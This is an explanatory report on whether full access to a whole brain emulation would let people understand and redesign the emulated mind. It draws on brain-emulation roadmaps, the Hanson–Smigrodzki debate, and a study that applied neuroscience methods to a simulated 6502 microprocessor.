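# Whether Full Access to an Emulated Brain Would Let Anyone Redesign It: Evidence from Neural Network Interpretability and Neuroscience

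## What a brain emulation is and what full access to it means

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has built one of a human brain. Later authors in the technical literature still take their definitions from *Whole Brain Emulation*, the roadmap that Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) wrote after a workshop at Oxford University.

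Since an emulation would be software, the people running it could read and overwrite every number in it. No neuroscientist has anything like that access to a living brain. But that access might not be enough to work out how the emulated mind functions and then redesign it, because the proposed way of building an emulation does not require knowing how a mind works.

### Neurons, synapses and the size of a human brain

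A neuron is a cell that sends electrical signals to other cells. Its branches, the dendrites, collect incoming signals. If these push the cell's voltage past a threshold, the cell fires a spike, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond, which runs down a long fibre, the axon. The axon ends in many terminals, and each terminal meets another neuron at a synapse. At most synapses, the terminal releases a chemical, a neurotransmitter, into a gap a few tens of nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), which makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. A synapse's strength is how much one spike changes the receiving cell's voltage. Strengths change with activity and experience. Neuroscientists call this plasticity, and much of learning and memory seems to depend on it.

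The connectome is the map of which neurons connect to which. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) point out in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that electron microscopes show this wiring but very little of the chemistry. The chemistry determines how strongly a synapse acts and how readily a cell fires. Neuromodulators such as dopamine can also spread beyond a single synapse and change how whole groups of cells respond. Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 known neuromodulators and thought an emulation would probably have to model all their interactions.

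The usual figure of 86 billion neurons in a human brain is a reasonable but rough estimate. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a single study of four male brains and found that four data points support only an average between 73 and 99 billion. Goriely found one other study that used the same counting method, and it gives 61 to 73 billion for five elderly women.

Synapses are even harder to count. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, cites a textbook estimate of around 100 trillion for the whole brain and another source that gives 150 trillion for the neocortex alone, so it is safe to say there are over 100 trillion. Nowinski calculates that for 86 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each, a list of every synapse would take 0.6 to 2 petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes), depending on whether it gives only the two cells involved or also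 the position and width of the contact. With 10,000 synapses per neuron, it would take 6 to 20 petabytes. These lists leave out the synapses' strengths and chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom included some changing state and estimated 8 to 10 petabytes for models at the level of single neurons. The estimates roughly agree, and a working model would probably take between one petabyte and a few tens of petabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the raw images behind it would take more than two million petabytes.

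### From a scan to a running model

Sandberg and Bostrom divided brain emulation into scanning, translation and simulation. In the version they thought most likely, scanning destroys the brain. Technicians fix the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice. The workshop's participants thought a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres would be enough.

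Translation turns images of brain slices into a model. Software traces each cell from slice to slice, finds the synapses, classifies the cells, estimates the numbers that describe how each part behaves, and stores the results in a database. Each neuron is modelled by an equation. In one of the simplest, the voltage leaks back towards its resting value, rises or falls with each incoming spike, and resets when it crosses a threshold and the cell fires. More detailed versions divide the cell into compartments and track the channels that let ions through its membrane. Many of the numbers in these equations can't be determined from the wiring alone, which is why Zanichelli and colleagues also want recordings from living brains.

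In the simulation step, a computer runs the emulation in increments of a millisecond or less, calculating the next state of every part from its present state and its inputs. It simulates a body and surroundings in the same way, because a brain without any senses deteriorates within days.

The roadmap's answer to how much detail an emulation needs depends on an assumption called scale separation. This is the assumption that at some size between atoms and whole brain regions, large-scale behaviour stops depending on finer detail. Computers have this property, so a programmer can ignore the individual currents in a chip, but turbulent fluids do not. Most of the workshop's participants expected the cut-off for brains to lie somewhere between spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them. Sandberg and Bostrom conceded that if there is no such cut-off, whole brain emulation is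 infeasible.

All of this is a long way off. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show its synapses is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that people have fully checked the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Complete wiring diagrams exist for worms and fruit flies, including the one in the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), and models built on such maps reproduce a few behaviours. Raw computing is further along. In 2024 a group at Fudan University ran 86 billion model neurons on some 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120th of natural speed. But the group had inferred the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number, according to *Building Brains on a Computer*,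 a 2025 report led by the physician Schons. Schons guesses that a first human emulation could come by the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars, but adds that the date could slip by 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience institute in Seattle, also speaks of a few decades. Schons expects the first models to pool data from many individuals, so they would not emulate any particular person.

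### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computer science, and a footnote to their roadmap defines it formally. The definition applies to any system with an internal state, where one rule turns the present state and input into the next state and a second rule turns the state into output. Another system simulates the original if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance, by whatever means. It emulates the original if, in addition, its rule for moving from one state to the next is the same, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

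Read strictly, the footnote excludes brains, because as few as three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and two copies of a chaotic system that start in slightly different states diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested a weaker standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation that meets it will do something the original might well have done, but it can't be used to predict what the original will actually do days later.

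Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but the diary holds far too little information to specify the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make up a memory, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it has none.

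By the 2008 definitions, the "digital twin" of the human brain that Stanford University has announced would be a simulation. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the plan is to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Full access to its numbers would be access to a model of brain scans, whose internal parts might not correspond to anything in a brain.

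### Building a mind without understanding it

The roadmap's most important claim for redesign is Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis that emulating a brain involves "little need for whole-system understanding". They proposed that it takes a database of all the necessary low-level facts about the brain and knowledge of the local rules by which its parts change from moment to moment. The builders could do without most knowledge of why a patch of cortex is organised as it is. For example, if the brain binds the features of an object together through rhythmic firing across many cells, and this rhythm arises from the properties of neurons and their connections, then a correct model of the neurons will produce the rhythm even if the builders don't know about it.

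They wrote that it is "entirely possible" to know every component of a brain and every interaction among them and still have no insight into how these produce intelligence or consciousness.

They accepted that builders would need some knowledge of the brain. Without knowing which data are relevant and what a healthy brain does, no one could tell a good emulation from a broken one. In practice they expected builders to have a broad understanding of low-level processes but far from a full account of high-level ones.

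Yet the same document lists, among the reasons for pursuing emulation, that it would provide "an ideal test bed" for neuroscience. The two statements are compatible, because experimenters might learn things from a finished emulation that its builders didn't need to know. But this is a hope, and it lacks its most obvious support, since a team could finish an emulation without learning how it works. Later writers share the hope: the Allen Institute looks forward to countless virtual experiments on brain disease, and Schons expects that people will come to understand brains by building them on computers. How much the experiments would teach depends on what an experimenter could do with a running emulation and on what counts as understanding.

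### What an operator could do

Full read-write access means being able to record, set, copy, pause and replay every state variable of a running system. For an emulation, this would mean the following.

- Operators could record any voltage or synapse strength at any moment. In living animals, the best recordings cover about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of a worm's neurons, usually too slowly to catch individual spikes.
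- They could set any variable to any value: silence one cell out of 86 billion, or double the strength of one synapse, and disturb nothing else in the process.
- They could copy the entire state, change one thing in the copy and run both. Biologists never get a control that matches this exactly.
- They could pause the run and spend a year studying the state between one millisecond and the next.
- They could replay a stretch of experience with the same inputs. If they also saved the random numbers that stand in for biological noise, every replay would come out the same.
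- They could undo a change by going back to a saved state.

Sandberg and Bostrom outlined much of this as ordinary system software around the emulated brain. The software would collect diagnostics, keep backups and offer services to outside experimenters.

Their figures imply that a spiking model with a quadrillion connections, four one-byte variables per connection and a thousand steps per second would generate about 4,000 petabytes of log for every simulated second. Nobody would keep that much data, so operators would save occasional snapshots along with the inputs and recompute any stretch they wanted to examine. In practice, "record everything" therefore means that analysts can get any data they request, but they must still know what to request.

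### Running, understanding and redesigning

Running a mind, understanding it and redesigning it are different goals. Running it requires the right parts and the right local rules. Understanding it requires a description short enough for an analyst to use and accurate enough to predict the effects of untried changes. Redesigning it means deliberately changing its organisation and correctly predicting the result.

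The full database of an emulation does not count as understanding in this sense, because it is as complicated as the brain it came from. Sandberg and Bostrom described understanding as a compressed representation in the experimenter's mind. An operator can always make a change and watch what happens, which is valuable but reveals the effect only afterward. Some useful interventions, such as running the emulation faster or raising the level of a simulated drug throughout the brain, are tuning rather than redesign, because they change a few global settings and require no knowledge of how the mind works.

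A usable description can be divided into three levels, which David Marr, a British neuroscientist who worked on vision in the 1970s, proposed for explaining any system that processes information. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why it solves that problem. The algorithmic level covers how it represents information and the steps it follows. The implementation level covers the physical machinery. Marr's example was a cash register, which solves the problem of addition. Its algorithm might be the schoolroom method of adding digits from the right and carrying, or a different one for binary numbers, and its machinery might be gears or transistors. You could know the position of every gear without knowing that the machine adds, or know that it adds without knowing which gear to change so that it can handle larger sums.

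An emulation supplies the complete implementation level by construction, but not the other two levels. Suppose an operator wanted to enlarge a person's working memory, the handful of items one can hold in mind at once. The operator could easily list every cell whose firing changes while the person holds a telephone number in mind. But enlarging working memory would also require facts about the algorithm, namely the form in which the brain holds the digits and what runs out at the seventh or eighth digit.

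### Artificial neural networks

Researchers can already read and write every part of one kind of complicated system with learned abilities, the artificial neural network. It consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the value of each unit in the previous layer by a number, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The multipliers are the network's weights, and the values the units take for a given input are its activations. The network takes an input, such as the words of a sentence, and passes it through many layers to produce an output, such as a guess at the next word.

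The weights start out random, as Schons explains in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, and a training program adjusts them automatically. The program feeds in an example and measures the error between the output and the right answer. It then uses backpropagation, a single backward sweep through the layers, to calculate whether slightly increasing each weight would make the error larger or smaller. In a procedure called gradient descent, it moves each weight a small step in the direction that shrinks the error and repeats the process with a great many more examples. By Schons's count, the largest networks of late 2025 had on the order of a trillion weights.

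All of these numbers are stored in a computer's memory. A developer can print any weight, change any activation in the middle of a calculation, or copy the network and run it again on the same input. Every operation listed for an emulation is already possible on artificial networks. In Marr's terms, the developers have the whole implementation and know what task they set in training, but since nobody chose the algorithm, nobody wrote it down.

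Schons stresses that artificial neural networks have very little in common with brain tissue, and a network's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, whereas a brain's synapses keep changing as it works. Still, these networks are the closest available test of what access alone can give an analyst, and they are in most respects an easier case than a brain.

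## The dispute over whether emulated minds could be redesigned

The writers in this dispute agree that an operator could run, copy and speed up an emulated mind, but disagree about whether the operator could also improve it.

### Extendible methods

The philosopher David Chalmers came to the question in *The Singularity* (2010) through an argument about machines more intelligent than people. The argument needs a step from human-level artificial intelligence to intelligence above that level. To support it, Chalmers calls a method of making intelligent systems extendible if people can easily improve the method to make more intelligent ones. Machine learning probably qualifies, because developers who reach the human level with a learning algorithm can refine the algorithm and train it for longer. Biological reproduction doesn't obviously qualify, because, as Chalmers points out, having better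 sex wouldn't make the resulting children geniuses.

Emulation has the same limitation. Better scans and finer models bring an emulation closer to the original brain, but once it behaves as the original does, more accuracy does not make it more intelligent. Chalmers concludes that emulation "on its own is not clearly a path" to intelligence above the human level and that some other method would have to supplement it. Emulations might still help. Large numbers of them on fast hardware could reach that level sooner, people might modify them to make them more intelligent, or people might learn enough about thinking from them to build something better.

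Chalmers doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence, so a sped-up emulation would only work faster, though it might invent an extendible method. Chalmers says only that modifying an emulation might be possible. The same passage notes that human brains might be at a local maximum, meaning that no easy change to a system like a brain makes it more intelligent. Chalmers finds this implausible as an obstacle to machine intelligence in general, but it is a more serious worry for redesigning an emulation, which has to start from a brain.

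### Object code without source code

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has defended the pessimistic view at greatest length. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes an economy in which emulations, or "ems", do almost all the work. He assumes that brains will still be poorly understood when ems arrive, so nobody can usefully reorganise them beyond "a limited set of tweaks". In forecasting very low wages, he assumes that about 1,000 useful tweaks are available, but these are closer to tuning than to redesign, since people can find them by trial and keep the ones that work. Ems in the book also grow mentally inflexible with experience, as people do, and have to retire within a few centuries of subjective time, which would be one of the first things to fix if anyone knew how to redesign a mind.

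Hanson is pessimistic because engineers could build an em without understanding how the whole brain works. In an interview with Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he compared building an em to moving an old program to a new computer. A programmer can watch the old program, guess how it works and write a new one, or can write an emulator, software that makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the old program unchanged without understanding it. Engineers could likewise create an em by understanding only how each type of brain cell processes signals. The roadmap's hypothesis about building without understanding relies on the same idea.

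A program is hard to change without that understanding. Programmers write source code, which has meaningful names, comments and some visible organisation. A compiler translates it into object code, the instructions that the machine executes, which lacks most of those aids. "Spaghetti code" is programmers' slang for a program whose parts depend on one another in so many ways that changing one part causes failures in others.

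In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) asked readers of extropy-chat, a mailing list about future technology, to imagine dozens of decades-old financial programs that do roughly the same jobs and survive only as object code. He thought it would be very hard to work out from these examples how to write one generic financial system, and that abstracting a generic mind from a set of human brains would be the same sort of task.

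The comparison holds for access, since an emulation's operator could read and change every part of a mind, just as the owner of object code can read and change every byte. Both would still lack a description at a useful level. The comparison may even make brains seem easier to understand than they are. Security analysts do work out what programs do from object code alone, but they know the conventions programmers follow, and no programmer wrote the brain.

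### Whether a few principles explain the brain

Rafal Smigrodzki, who had spent some years on a failed search for genes that wire one part of the brain, thought the comparison was wrong. In the March mailing-list thread *sciam blog article*, Smigrodzki (2016) argued that the midbrain and the structures beneath it are a tangle that genes specify in detail. The cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, is highly modular and most likely runs one fairly uniform algorithm, which also governs how the cortex rewires itself. In this account, experience supplies most of the rest. Smigrodzki's analogy was AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that had just beaten the champion Lee Sedol. A description of its learning algorithm would be many times shorter than a description of the system after millions of games.

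If that is right, redesign would be easier. In June, Smigrodzki argued that one would need only "a small number of principles" to build a generic emulated mind, which would then organise itself from what it learned. The AlphaGo analogy, however, doesn't fully support this argument. Although AlphaGo's developers wrote its learning algorithm, knowing the algorithm didn't tell them why AlphaGo preferred one move to another. Knowing the brain's learning principles might let someone grow a new mind, but editing an existing person's memories or habits would require knowing what that person's brain had learned and how it had stored it.

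Hanson instead disputed the premise, arguing that even if most of the brain is simple, people might need a long time to find substitutes for a small complicated part. Hanson also asked for evidence that a good model of the cortex would be enough to do most human jobs. Smigrodzki cited the effects of brain damage, recordings of brain activity during thought, comparisons of primate brains, primate genetics and the history of AI. For example, damage to the cortex can take away arithmetic or speech, while a small brainstem injury can abolish movement or sensation without affecting higher abilities. A large enough brainstem injury causes unconsciousness, but Smigrodzki likened this to unplugging AlphaGo.

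This is decent evidence about where intelligence is located but weak evidence about how simple it is, because an injury that removes someone's arithmetic doesn't reveal the method the lost tissue used. Smigrodzki also conceded that although the cortex is modular at small scales, the layout of its larger areas is not, and the connections between those areas matter a great deal for uniquely human abilities. A redesigner may therefore most want to understand the part that isn't modular.

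The June exchange covered modularity more directly. Smigrodzki pointed to brain-machine interfaces, in which a few hundred electrodes and some software move a limb without help from the cerebellum or the spinal cord. He argued that if such crude equipment can separate the brain into useful parts, an operator with access to the state of every cell should do much better, and could protect a person's most important memories while clearing out accumulated clutter. Hanson replied that one example didn't show brains to be any more modular than ordinary software. He said nobody knew that the brain's parts were all written in the same "language", or that a few principles would work without masses of other detail. He added that the problem would be just as hard if the comparison were with old statistical programs, which do learn from data, instead of financial programs.

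Hanson has the stronger argument on this point. The interface reads signals about intended movement and replaces the machinery downstream of them, so the mind that forms the intention stays as it was. But Smigrodzki also observed that old software comes with a few programmers' comments at best, whereas whole scientific disciplines are devoted to describing the brain. This is a fair objection, and Hanson's reply doesn't address it, although scientists who could model every type of cell might still know little about how a hundred million of them work together.

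Hanson's later essay *How Does Brain Code Differ?* takes the firmer position that brains are less modular than artificial code. In a modular system, a change to one part forces few changes elsewhere. Programmers can add a new function by writing a fairly separate piece of code in a blank file. Evolution couldn't do that, because every new function needed brain tissue, which uses a lot of resources, so it kept reworking what was already there. Hanson thinks this produced a well-integrated package that is "hard to understand and modify". He also offers the optimists some support. Artificial code becomes harder to change as people adapt it, which programmers call software rot, and what a person learns seems to rot too. But Hanson sees little sign of rot in the older, evolved systems that do the learning. If anyone could separate those systems from the rest, a mind regrown from them might be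 young again.

### Faster experiments

Access would also make experiments much quicker, which matters even if brains are as tangled as Hanson thinks. Smigrodzki estimated that altering a mouse's genes, measuring the effects and starting the next round takes from six months to a couple of years and requires a university laboratory. A programmer can change some code and see the first results in five minutes. Smigrodzki put the difference at four orders of magnitude in time and cost. For time, that is if anything low, since six months is more than 50,000 times as long as five minutes.

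The five-minute figure comes from AI research, however, and applying it to emulated brains is optimistic. Much of the delay with mice comes from producing the altered animals, which emulation would make unnecessary, but the brain would still need time to show an effect. At 1/120th of natural speed, the rate of Fudan University's 2024 simulation, one day of an emulated mouse's learning would take four months. Smigrodzki's speed-up therefore depends on better hardware and on how slowly the behaviour in question unfolds. Smigrodzki also described software research as tweaking code and "seeing what sticks", which can find an improvement without explaining it.

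Similar arguments go back to a 2008 online debate between Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints with guest posts by Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller. Hanson described companies racing to build emulations and then making them cheaper to run by simplifying the model, checking each time that the emulated person stayed sane. He expected this to make emulations several orders of magnitude more efficient before the easy gains ran out. The next step would be to reorganise minds, and his experience in AI suggested that those problems would be "very hard to crack", though a society made rich by emulations might solve them.

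Shulman thought this underrated the researchers, who could themselves be emulations of the best scientists. They might spend a century of their own time on the relevant literature in eight hours, then split into a million copies. They could also experiment on working emulations "to precisely understand the workings of human minds". A century in eight hours is a speed-up of about 110,000 times, so this too assumes a great deal of hardware.

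Shulman also described the process with a rate of change. Let *s* be the number of researcher-years spent so far on improving emulation design, *h* the amount of hardware, and *e*(*s*) the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, given what those years have taught. Then, with hardware fixed:

d*s*/d*t* = *h* · *e*(*s*)

If *e* grows in proportion to *s*, the accumulated research doubles at regular intervals. If *e* grows faster than that, progress explodes. If *e* levels off, research accumulates at a constant rate. Hanson in effect predicts that *e* levels off once people have found the easy shortcuts. The equation counts minds per machine, so even an explosion in *e* would produce more researchers, but not necessarily better ones.

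Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson that modifying an emulated brain would be difficult, and thought it might take superhuman intelligence. But Yudkowsky saw a contradiction in Hanson's position. He argued that making an emulated bird orders of magnitude more efficient without understanding how it works is a much stronger claim than emulating the bird, and that any technology that could do this to a person without causing insanity could also upgrade the person. Hanson replied that the efficiency gains were relative to a first emulation that would probably include far too much detail. Hanson's reply seems right, because an engineer could find many unnecessary variables by deleting them and seeing no change, without learning which changes would improve someone's memory.

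Shulman's suggestions for keeping emulated workers loyal were also ways to control them without understanding how their minds worked. Operators would test each modified copy and go back to a saved state if its values had shifted.

### Two routes to an emulation

Hanson and Smigrodzki both assume that builders could get an emulation running first and understand it later. That order may not be possible. In nursing mammals, certain neurons in the hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin, which makes the milk flow. These cells were unusually easy to reach, and researchers knew exactly what behaviour a model had to reproduce, but they still needed decades to build one that reproduced it, in 2008. The model had to include chemicals released from the dendrites, the branches of a neuron that normally receive signals.

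People building an emulation of a whole brain would meet many such oddities, often without knowing what the cells were for. When the emulation behaved wrongly, they would have trouble telling which omission caused the error. Some brain mechanisms also work over hours. An animal learns to avoid a food if it becomes sick several hours after eating it, and recording the relevant cells for a few seconds at a time would miss the process behind this. The builders might have to work out what each circuit does before the emulation would work at all.

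The two possible routes to an emulated mind lead to opposite answers about whether it could be redesigned. If builders copy the brain's parts, they get a system they can't read, which behaves like a particular person and mostly breaks when anyone alters it at random. If they instead reverse-engineer the brain's algorithms and rewrite them in software, they understand much of the mind before they first run it. If the oddities are as common as they seem, the second route is more likely to succeed.

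Understanding the algorithms well enough to write them is also the more dangerous route. People could run many copies of an emulation they didn't understand, but they couldn't easily turn it into something else. A team that had written the algorithms itself could give a mind ten times as many cortical neurons, or replace its inborn drives with a drive to raise a company's share price. The team's methods would be hard to keep secret, and once they were public, others could do the same. In practice, the two routes might be combined, since builders might have to understand the hypothalamus but could still copy the cortex without understanding it.

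Even a partly understood emulation may be a poor starting point for building something more intelligent. Small chemical changes already alter how people think and feel. Sedatives such as benzodiazepines impair the formation of memories, and some antidepressants change how people process emotion. Making a person much more intelligent would be a far larger intervention, with side effects that would be hard to recognise and interpret. Developers of artificial systems choose the architecture and have put far more work into inspecting it, so an augmented emulation would be harder to interpret than a synthetic AI of similar ability. But crude, brain-wide changes can also have fairly dependable effects, as they do with these drugs, and Hanson's tweaks require only that.

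### Claims that evidence could decide

Nobody can measure how quickly a million sped-up scientists would solve an unsolved problem, so arguments that rest on them will stay speculative for some time. Much of the rest of the dispute can be tested. Hanson's object-code argument implies that people with complete access to a complicated system can still be unable to describe how it works. Engineers know every connection in certain old microchips, and developers can read every weight of an artificial neural network, so researchers can check how much complete access has helped people understand these systems.

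Experiments can also test whether brains are modular. Using Hanson's definition, an experimenter can alter one part of a nervous system and count how many others have to change before the whole works properly again. Animals whose wiring biologists have fully mapped are the natural place to start. The claim that a few principles are enough has two parts that need separate evidence, since a short learning rule might explain how a brain develops and still leave its learned contents unreadable. Researchers can separate the two cleanly in artificial networks, because developers know the learning rule exactly.

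If Hanson is right, people will find many useful adjustments to emulated minds by trial and error, but most attempts at deliberate reorganisation will fail or do unexpected damage elsewhere. If Smigrodzki and Shulman are right, fast experiments with full access should teach researchers enough to predict a change's effects before they make it. Researchers can already test such predictions on artificial neural networks.

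## Neuroscience methods tested on a microprocessor

A test of complete access needs a complicated system that somebody already understands, so that the results can be checked. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used an old computer chip. They simulated it, recorded every part of it, applied seven kinds of analysis that neuroscientists use on brains, and compared the results with what engineers know about the chip.

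### The chip

The chip was the MOS 6502. It and a close variant, the 6507, ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari game console. The Visual6502 group had already copied the chip by much the same steps that Sandberg and Bostrom proposed for a brain. They removed the casing with hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and used software and hand labelling to trace 3,510 transistors and the wires between them. A transistor is a switch with three terminals, and the voltage on one controls whether current flows between the other two. Given the wiring and this rule, a simulator can run the original games, even if its programmers don't know what any of the circuits are for. So, at least for this chip, people can build a faithful copy without understanding the whole.

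Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall for ten seconds each, as stand-ins for three behaviours of an animal. The data cover only the games starting up and running without a player, because the simulator was too slow to play on and nobody had reconstructed the hardware that reads the joystick.

Engineers describe the 6502 at several levels. At the highest level, the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. An instruction might tell it to add two numbers held in registers, which are small stores inside the chip. Decoding that instruction switches on the arithmetic unit, which contains a row of adders, one for each binary digit. Each adder consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Electrical engineering students learn this from a handful of diagrams and can then work out what the chip will do with a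 program it has never run. Jonas and Kording hoped for this kind of description.

### Wiring and lesions

They first analyzed the wiring, using an algorithm they had developed for connectomes that sorts cells into types by which other cells they connect to and how far away those are. In the part of the chip that contains three of its registers, the algorithm found one type that holds a value from one clock tick to the next, two types that mostly work as inverters (which turn a 1 into a 0 and the reverse), and others that control the flow of data in and out of the registers. These roles are real, but the chip has only one physical kind of transistor, so the "types" describe positions in a circuit. An analyst who had only this list would not learn that the circuit stores numbers or that instructions control when it does so.

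For the lesion study, Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. All three games did in 1,565 cases (about 45 per cent), and none did in 1,560 (44 per cent). Another 200 lesions stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. The paper's counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, but this small error doesn't affect the argument.

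Each of the 186 transistors is necessary for the opening of one game and not for the openings of the other two, but none of them is specialized for that game. A game is a list of instructions on a cartridge, and a transistor does some small job, such as passing on a carry in an adder. If the opening of Donkey Kong needs that job and the other two openings don't, lesioning the transistor stops only Donkey Kong. A researcher could call it a "Donkey Kong transistor", but the same lesion would also stop a fourth game that needed the same job. The finding is correct for the three openings tested and is a poor guide to any other program.

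The remaining counts need the same caution. The 1,565 lesions counted as harmless include those to any transistor used only by instructions that the three game openings never run. Each lesion jammed a transistor on, and jamming it off might have given different counts.

### Recordings of activity

The other five analyses used recordings. Jonas and Kording treated each moment when a transistor switched from off to on as a spike.

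Neuroscientists often plot a cell's firing against some property of what the animal sees, and call the result a tuning curve. Jonas and Kording plotted each transistor's switching against the brightness of the last pixel sent to the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned, some with the kind of single clean peak that vision researchers look for. None of the five they displayed directly helps set brightness. The tuning probably arises because both the chip's activity and the screen's brightness change between stages of the game.

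Jonas and Kording next measured correlations among 64 transistors. Almost any two seemed to switch nearly independently, but shuffling the data greatly changed the number that switched together, which would not have happened if the transistors were independent. In the chip, this combination of weak pairwise correlations and strong overall coordination arises from identical switches joined by wires. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in nerve tissue, and often hope it will help explain how neurons interact.

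Brain scanners and many electrodes pick up the summed activity of many cells in a region, so Jonas and Kording also averaged the transistor switching within patches of the chip. The averages looked much like brain signals. Each region had its own rhythms, and power fell with frequency in roughly the pattern that some neuroscientists take as a sign that the brain stays near a critical point between order and disorder. The chip's rhythms are by-products of whatever program is running.

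The regional averages then went into an analysis of Granger causality, a statistical method for guessing which region influences which. It compares two ways of predicting a signal *Y*, one from its own past and one that adds the past of another signal *X*:

*Y*(*t*) = Σ *a*ₖ *Y*(*t* − *k*) + *e*(*t*)

*Y*(*t*) = Σ *a*′ₖ *Y*(*t* − *k*) + Σ *b*ₖ *X*(*t* − *k*) + *e*′(*t*)

If the errors *e*′ are reliably smaller than the errors *e*, then *X* "Granger-causes" *Y*. The usual measure is ln(var *e* / var *e*′), which is zero when *X* does not improve the prediction. Jonas and Kording used a version that also takes the other regions into account, with 20 past time steps. It correctly detected that the instruction decoder affects the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds results. But it falsely detected an influence between the two halves of the decoder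 during Donkey Kong, although they work independently, and it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers during Pitfall. Nobody could have told the correct results from the wrong ones without the engineers' diagrams.

Finally, they applied dimension reduction, which replaces thousands of signals with a few underlying ones, to all the transistors at once. Their method approximates *X*, the table of every transistor's activity over time, as closely as possible by multiplying two much smaller tables, *W* and *H*, that have no negative entries. They chose six underlying signals because six gave the results that were easiest to interpret, and compared them with 25 signals whose meaning engineers know. Two of the six followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that marks whether the chip is reading from memory or writing to it.

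This is the most impressive result of the seven, since the chip does have a two-phase clock and a read-write line. But Jonas and Kording recognised them because they already had the list of 25. Finding the clock also reveals little about how the chip processes information. None of the analyses revealed the chip's cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions. Jonas and Kording concluded that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but that "they would not understand it given the approaches they are currently taking".

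### Why more data might not bring understanding

Jonas and Kording took their idea from *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002), in which a cell biologist imagines biologists trying to repair a broken transistor radio with the methods they use on cells. They would buy many identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One laboratory would find that the music depends on a long metal object and name it the Most Important Component. Another would find radios that work without it but need a piece of graphite. The two would disagree until somebody noticed a switch that selects which of these parts, presumably aerials for different wavebands, the radio uses. These methods could repair a radio with a burnt-out part, because the damage is visible and the part is easy to replace. They would fail if several adjustable parts were out of tune, because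 neither the parts' appearance nor their connections would reveal the fault.

Lazebnik blamed the biologists' language. They draw diagrams in which arrows join a favourite protein to everything else, whereas an engineer's circuit diagram follows fixed rules and gives quantities that any engineer can calculate with. The chip study supports his complaint about removing parts. It also casts doubt on his proposed cure, a more formal language, because Jonas and Kording had an exact and complete wiring diagram and an exact rule for every component, and their analyses still did not explain how the chip processes information. Lazebnik also noted that engineers reading a circuit diagram recognise familiar modules such as amplifiers. They know the conventions of circuit design, as security analysts know those of object code, but nobody knows the conventions of a cortex.

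Lazebnik's test for understanding a system was whether you can fix it. This test works for radios but is too easy for an emulation, because its operators could restore a saved state to undo any damage they caused. They would need understanding to repair faults the brain already had when it was scanned, or to improve on the original brain.

In *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) asked readers to suppose that researchers could measure every connection, all the activity and all the plasticity in a circuit while the animal behaves. Researchers already have this kind of access to artificial neural networks, yet Gao and Ganguli thought that no one had a meaningful understanding of them.

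Their standard for understanding comes from the physicist Richard Feynman, who held that we understand an equation when we can say something about its solutions without solving it. Engineers, for example, can say a lot about how a fluid will flow without computing the full flow. By the same standard, if the only way to predict what a brain will do is to run a detailed simulation of it, nobody understands that brain, however accurate the simulation.

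An emulation's operator could still test any single change on a copy, but someone would have to think of the change first, because 100 trillion synapses allow far too many possible changes to search blindly. With a description that passes Feynman's test, the operator would know where to look. The date of Gao and Ganguli's argument weakens it. In 2015 they could list only a few general results, such as how the complexity of what a network can compute grows with its number of layers, and none explained what a particular trained network was doing. Since then, mechanistic interpretability has grown into a field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs, so Gao and Ganguli's observation describes a starting point and can't settle what is possible.

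In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues argued that researchers should usually analyse behaviour in detail before looking for the neural machinery that produces it. Knowing that a circuit is necessary for a behaviour, or that stimulating it triggers the behaviour, doesn't tell you what steps the circuit carries out. In Marr's terms, it is much harder to work out the algorithm from the machinery than from a careful analysis of the problem the animal has to solve.

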